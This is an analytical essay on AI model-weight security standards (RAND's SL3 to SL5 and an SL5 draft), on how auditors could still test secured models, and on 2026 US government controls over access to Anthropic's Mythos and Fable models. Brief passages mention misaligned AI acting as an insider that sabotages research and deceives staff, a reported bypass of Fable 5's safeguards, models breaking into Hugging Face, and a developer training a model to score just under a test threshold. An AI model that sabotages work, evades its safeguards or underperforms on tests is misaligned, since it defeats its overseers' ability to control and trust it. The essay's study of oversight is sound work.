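Some experts insisted the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought copy-resistant software could ease the conflict. But popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals fail the SL3 benchmark because they give full access to the weights, so auditors who want white-box access would need new tools as well as permission.

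The second group has only five controls, but their effects are drastic. Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, a researcher at the fourth level couldn't use the model without an escort from the fifth. A company with 300 researchers would have to clear most of them for the level meant for custodians of the weights, or employ many escorts. A later version could avoid this by setting easier entry rules for rooms that contain only terminals, which would also help auditors.

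### Whether an outsider could still query the model

Nobody could query an SL5 model over the internet under the draft. An auditor would have to come in person, and a visit might go like this:

1. The developer screens the auditor before opening an account.
2. The auditor hands over any phone and enters the Red Zone with an escort, who stays throughout while the developer logs everything.
3. The auditor's test questions go into a separate staging area, where software checks them for attacks and a person reviews whatever it flags.
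4. The auditor runs the tests from a terminal outside the enclave, and the answers come back through the limit on outgoing data.
5. Several people approve the results before they leave the building, if the developer follows RAND's rule for isolated networks.

The draft neither forbids nor provides for terminal use by escorted visitors. Two of its steps would also hinder an auditor unless the developer made exceptions. The screening treats jailbreaks as malicious code, so it would block the prompts an auditor needs to test safeguards. To save capacity, the draft also suggests removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave, which would deprive the auditor of some of the best evidence of deception.

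The visit would also take twice the escort time of an ordinary supervised visit, because two authorised people have to be in the room.

An outsider might instead build its own Red Zone and connect it to the developer's network. Intelligence agencies already have rooms that follow the same rules, but a small auditor would have to build one, so strict security would tend to favour agencies over independent auditors. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens, and the US nationality restrictions of June 2026 make that question more pressing. It is also unsettled whether a long-distance link can withstand a hostile state, even with two layers of encryption.

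RAND's own version of SL5 is less restrictive for remote users because it makes an exception for models in regular use whose weights sit in tamperproof devices. These devices can run or fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. They could serve the public, the developer's staff, or another organisation on its own premises. An agency could then run a model on a classified network without holding a copy that its administrators could steal. But RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and many design questions remained, including how to copy weights from one device to another.

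| | Who can get near the weights | How an outsider could query the model |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 | At most 20, 50 or 100 people, depending on the type of access | Over the internet, with monitoring and a limit on each account |
| RAND's SL4 | The same, with an explicit ban on third parties | Through simple, specialised hardware that limits total output |
| RAND's SL5 | The same, and nobody alone | Through tamperproof devices that developers don't yet have |
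| The SL5 draft | Vetted custodians, in pairs | In person under escort, or from another Red Zone |

At SL4, the cap on total output limits how many people can use the model. RAND's example is a yearly cap of 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 50 GB for a 1,000 GB model. Ordinary text takes about four bytes per token, so the site could send out 12.5 billion tokens a year, or 34 million a day. If each user's AI agents produced a million tokens a day, that would be enough for 34 users, including the developer's own staff in other buildings. Compressing the text as much as Rinberg and Carrell's team did would raise the number to nearly 700.

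That is plenty for an auditing programme but far too little for a popular product. Some of RAND's experts objected to such limits for this reason, while others thought they would be very effective and need not interfere with legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different models, because an unreleased model with a few hundred users could operate within a limit that would make a public one impossible to sell.

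### How far developers are from this level

No developer is known to have reached SL5. In 2026, the task force was still building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of its engineers published by MATS, a research training programme. At the lower security levels, RAND's study of know-how leaks suggests that most leading developers might already be taking many of the recommended measures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says existing standards don't treat weights as critical data, so developers either run their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise.

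Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats it covers, according to Anthropic (2026). It would probably not cover an auditor recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. As written, this public commitment falls short of full SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

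The July policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but as a goal for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that a developer with stricter rules than its competitors might fall behind, with worse results for safety. In February, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgement that companies can't yet protect their weights against states.

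The first reason applies less strongly to security than to a pause in development, because a company that protects its weights better than its rivals still benefits if thieves target the rivals instead, as they may. The reason is stronger for avoiding measures that would slow research, and SL4 and SL5 include many such measures.

Anthropic's real defences may be better than its promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that it has begun two ambitious security research projects, but the public version leaves out details that could help attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how much progress the company has made. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai) proposes protection against leading state-backed groups, or roughly SL4, as the default for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. Anthropic's unilateral commitments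 don't guarantee this level of protection.

Moving up a level takes years. In May 2025, the task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Once the preparations are complete, it wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But the task force's draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the buildings and chips it requires are ready.

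The draft doesn't estimate the total cost, but RAND gives rough staffing figures. For SL3, it lists at least two dozen security specialists or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. For SL4, it lists about 100 or more people, at least ten of them with experience of state attackers. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, 100 specialists would cost $50 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford.

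Slower research would probably be a bigger drawback. The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves and requires every program to pass tests and be signed before it can run there. RAND expects popular machine-learning software to fail an SL4 review because it depends on so much outside code. A developer would have to put great effort into securing that software or write its own.

### Too few people to notice

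Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that developing highly advanced AI in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. He expected that, by default, only a company's leaders, its security staff and a few internal teams would know what its latest systems could do. Too few experts would then be looking for mistakes in how the company controlled those systems, and the people in charge could gain enormous power without anyone else being able to object. SL5 would make this secrecy much easier, though it wouldn't make a project secret by itself.

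The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance that somebody notices a problem. Suppose each person working with a model has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a particular serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 64 per cent with 20 people and 97 per cent with 70. Adding more people after that raises the chance only slightly, while the risk of a leak keeps growing.

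These figures make a closed group look better than it is. People who work together tend to share assumptions and a financial interest in the project's success, so the twentieth insider may add much less than the first outsider. Noticing a problem also does no good unless the person can tell somebody who will act on it. Staff at the fifth level have signed the strictest agreements, and the company's own security chief or site manager accredits the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

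Excluding people still leaves the model inside. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* describes how AI models have gained authorised access to classified data and restricted networks, so they could do the kinds of damage that human insiders can. The SL5 draft identifies this danger, but its first version contains no measures specifically against it. Because an SL5 facility admits fewer people, a model that sabotaged research there would have fewer people to deceive.

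### Nobody oversees a stolen copy

The opposing argument is that once a model is stolen, neither the developer nor any outside overseer can control how the thief uses it. If the model can automate AI research, the thief can also use it to build successors that no outsider has tested. The developer might respond to the theft by cutting safety work to stay ahead.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources than a state. If so, defences that were strong enough to stop a criminal group last year may not stop the same group this year. The need for computing power limits what a small group could do with a stolen model, but it would hardly limit a major state.

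Strict security can also help prevent abuse by the developer. Two-person approval stops an executive from copying the weights alone, and a log that nobody can edit preserves evidence. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the company's rules on internal use. RAND's SL4 includes telling staff how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. These measures work only if the people running them don't answer solely to the executives they are supposed to restrain.

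The risk of theft is mainly a reason to keep people away from the weights. Kokotajlo argues mainly for letting more people know what a model can do, test it, and see how the company uses it, and hardly any of that requires a copy of the weights. The two arguments conflict directly over the few controls that keep people from using the model at all. The case for strict controls is weaker there, because a tester's login gives no access to the weights unless other defences fail.

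### Few people with weights, many with remote access

The obvious compromise is to give very few people access to the weights and let many more use the model remotely, under supervision. RAND's SL3 already does this by capping the number of people with access to the weights while letting the public send prompts. At SL4, the compromise still works for hundreds of users. Beyond that, it requires either the tamperproof devices or a network of secure rooms. Developers appear to be far from meeting SL5, so a company that refuses remote access today can't cite SL5 as the reason.

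The compromise doesn't work for a secret project, because outsiders can't ask to test a model they have never heard of. A developer could reveal that the model exists and roughly what it can do without giving anyone access, though even this would show rivals how far ahead it was. If that is too much to publish, the developer could tell a small independent body instead. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is useful, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and a government project would need a different kind of overseer.

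On a network open only to people with security clearances, the agency may be the only party able to read the logs. Tamperproof devices would protect the weights but wouldn't reveal what officials were using the model for. An inspector general or a legislative committee's staff could check, provided they had clearances, the authority to read the logs and no stake in the operation. A few cleared auditors could also test the model on the same network. Both arrangements give access to only a few people, so the public would have to rely on those people being independent.

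The hardest case is a model whose answers are secret. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets that SL5 must protect, because a rival could use them to copy the model or work out how it was made. When a model does AI research, its answer may describe a new training method. Limits on outgoing data cannot protect something that short, and a log would only show afterwards who had read it.

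For such a model, the developer could let outsiders choose the tests but receive only the scores. It could also let them use the model for safety research and cyber defence while blocking questions about how to train better models. Auditors trying to measure how fast the model could improve its successors would still need answers to those questions, and would have to read them in a Red Zone.

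## How US security measures changed access in 2026

In 2026, the US government began deciding who could use some of the most capable American models, citing national security. By December, federal agencies and many US companies had more access than in April, but allied governments could no longer rely on theirs.

At first, even American agencies had uneven access. An April Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted the company. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, didn't get full access until about 10 June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations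 access, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump refused to sign a first draft of the order on 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days and that the signed version allows up to 30.

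The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
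3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models and lets developers choose whether to hand over access, but they can't opt out of the "covered" label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA applies this label using a test that developers can't see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026).

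To protect models and trade secrets while agencies have access, the order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right topics, but the order sets no standard for any of them. It doesn't specify whether agencies get a copy of the weights or only a login, the choice that most affects the risk of theft. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to rely on other laws or any contract it had signed.

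One part of the order widens access considerably. It tells CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have far smaller security teams than the companies that first received Mythos Preview.

How much the government's head start slows outsiders depends on how fast models improve. In Nardo's forecast, a three-month delay, about as long as the May draft allowed, leaves outsiders at about 70 per cent of the developer's pace in June 2028 and 11 per cent in February 2029. If progress is even within each three-month period, a 30-day delay would leave them at about 90 and 47 per cent on those dates. The 30-day delay would not slow them at all if the developer would have spent that time on its own tests anyway.

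The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners. A developer that intends to keep a model for its own researchers has no such release date, so the order gives it little reason to show the model to anyone else. These models would give a few insiders the greatest advantage.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic launched one model in two versions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, lacked some of those safeguards.

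At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It required the company to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that a demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The administration said that Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously,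 according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger.

The stated concern was that people could get answers the safeguards should have blocked, not that they could steal the weights. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote of "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods reaching people who shouldn't have them. Nolan's account of the dispute also mentions fear of unauthorised Chinese access. Both phrases could include theft, but they fit account misuse at least as well.

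The directive would have done little to prevent theft of the weights, because customers can't access them through their logins. Its ban on foreign staff might have helped slightly. If a quarter of the people who could copy the weights were foreign nationals, and they were no more likely to leak than their colleagues, excluding them would have cut the risk from staff by about a quarter. The ban would not have made Anthropic harder to hack, and it might have removed people working on security.

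Export law was also poorly suited to this purpose. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to something doesn't count as releasing it. The department could in principle have put the models on its control list. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule on sending weights abroad. The department rescinded that rule in May 2025, 13 months before the administration stopped foreigners from using a model remotely.

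The directive also affected the government's own work. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported on 24 June that parts of the NSA could no longer use the model. Agencies sometimes want their own copy of the weights in case a company cuts them off, but this order came from the government, so an agency would presumably have had to obey it even with a copy on its own servers.

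Access came back in two steps. The first was on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. The list had roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic described the first group as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. European organisations, to which Anthropic had been trying to widen access, had to wait.

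On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, according to a letter described by DW. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody outside the talks knew what the company had changed, especially to keep foreign nationals out.

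OpenAI had received no such directive, but on 26 June it offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said the government's reviews were not sustainable. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

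### A framework that few people have read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A September Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House showed the final version to invited companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory.

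What the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. An August Axios *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, it limits which employees can use a model, and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who had access.
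- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, instead of a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to public release as possible, not early versions.

Detailed logs and limits on staff would reduce the risk from insiders, though drawing reviewers from several agencies could offset some of that reduction. The word "storage" suggests that agencies may hold the model weights, but it could also describe a model that the developer runs for them at a secure site.

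The preference for nearly finished models makes reviews more useful for release decisions, because the government tests something close to what the public will get. It also means the government may not see a model until the developer's staff have used it for months.

The framework doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." So holding back a closed American model for a month will protect less as open Chinese models approach its abilities.

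Secrecy also causes practical problems, because many tech companies don't know what the rules say. People in the industry told Semafor that companies the White House hasn't briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that the rules exist to protect the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune (2026)).

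The order classifies the tests but not the framework, which the White House still hadn't published by mid-October. Classifying the tests makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the framework's rules on storage, nondisclosure and the choice of partners. According to Axios, the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

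### The NSA and foreign governments

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that this could mean using a company's own service, running a version inside a government network, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model.

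A separate national security directive from June supports the NSA's ambition by requiring defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. It also requires them to buy from several suppliers, which would have softened the loss of Mythos 5 that same month.

The NSA's two roles now conflict, because its director decides which models are covered and the agency also wants to use them. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it has been testing whether Mythos can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and using it to check the defences of US military networks. A low threshold for coverage would give the agency an early look at more models, and it may not want to tell a software maker about a flaw that is useful for spying. Developers can refuse access, but they may not feel free to after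 just watching the government shut down a competitor's model.

Civilian testers appear to have lost influence. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that the administration had told CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports are right, the public now learns less from the government about these models, even though the government has gained more access to them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a law that makes a civilian-led body responsible for testing.

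Allied governments have had the least certainty about access. Anthropic let Britain's AISI help test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before launch. By September AISI's access to new models was in doubt, until the White House reportedly reversed course in October. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even if the reversal lasts, it helps only Britain, and Japan or France would have no published rule to rely on.

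### Exclusion, capture and the security case

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published in June, describes these events as "securitisation". The term means that officials present an issue as an urgent threat, which justifies exceptional measures and lets a smaller group make decisions without the usual debate and disclosure. RUSI accepts that governments can have good reasons to see a model, and that developers can have good reasons to give users different levels of access. It objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria and that people denied access cannot appeal.

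RUSI expects countries that lose access to turn to their own models or to open Chinese ones. That would be a poor result for US security, because Washington can't switch off an open model. But some of RUSI's examples don't show that the June measures caused this shift. Chile's president announced the regional model Latam-GPT in February, four months before the directive, and a British industry coalition can hardly have planned its "fully sovereign" model in the days after the directive. The shutdown probably strengthened an existing trend.

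RUSI warns more sharply of capture. Without shared standards, each company negotiates alone with a government that can reward cooperation with contracts or punish refusal. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, fits that warning well but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had its own reasons for caution with a model that could help hackers.

People with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, thinks the export controls may have been legitimate but worries about what a president could do with the same powers in secret. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee getting early access to the best models before an election while the Democratic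 National Committee does not. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the order doesn't require the government to publish its list of partners, so the public might not find out if it did.

The administration argues that the country's defenders need the best models quickly and that its adversaries must not get them. In the executive order, it promises rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology" and protection of American inventions from theft. Giving defenders a head start makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, since 30 days may be enough to repair many of them before attackers have a similar tool. The directive worked against this aim by taking Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it and leaving allies without it.

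Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its main objection was that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would, if applied consistently, stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, but testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that worked across a wide range of attacks.

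The order couldn't have created a compulsory scheme by itself. According to Just Security, that would have required either an existing law, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. The programme is voluntary but carries a threat, because any developer that declines to take part knows that the Commerce Department can use export controls again.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets out compulsory powers in a published law. Article 91 lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it require access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. A request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, so the company knows what it is being asked for and can challenge it in court, whereas a company in the American scheme may not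 know how the NSA tested its model.

Published powers don't guarantee better access, though. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, but have often cooperated with testing institutes that can't fine them. The Act also deals mainly with models on the European market, so it would probably do little for an evaluator who wanted to examine a model that a California company used only for its own research.

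### Who gained access and who lost it

On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). In April, Anthropic had given about 50 invited organisations access to Mythos Preview.

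| Group | Before the directive | During the June restrictions | By November |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security agencies | The NSA used Mythos Preview early; CISA waited two months | Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | Up to 30 days' early access to covered models, if developers agree |
| US companies defending networks | About 50 organisations, not all American, had Mythos Preview in April | Lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more | Can apply for Mythos 5.2 |
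| General public | Gained Fable 5 on 9 June | Lost it for 18 days | Has Fable 5.2, with safeguards |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Could use both versions | Lost both, then regained Mythos 5 after two weeks | Restored |
| Allied governments | AISI tested Fable 5 before launch | Lost access with other users | Britain's access reportedly restored; no published rule for others |
| Independent auditors | Depended on developers' consent | Lost access with other users | Still depend on developers' consent |

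US agencies gained the most. They now have a recognised way to get access to models before other partners, though developers can still refuse. US companies with a defensive use for these models also benefited, but Anthropic would probably have admitted many of them without the order, since it was already trying to expand the programme in the spring.

The general public lost little in the end. Allied governments lost more, because a country that relies on testing models before their release can't base its plans on access that the US government may withdraw overnight. Smaller developers are also at a disadvantage, because the largest companies helped shape rules that the smaller ones haven't been allowed to read.

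Auditors kept roughly the access they had, but their position relative to the government got worse. The order reserves first access for agencies and includes independent evaluators only if the developer and the government choose them as trusted partners. An auditor hoping to be chosen would have a reason not to criticise the developer or the government.
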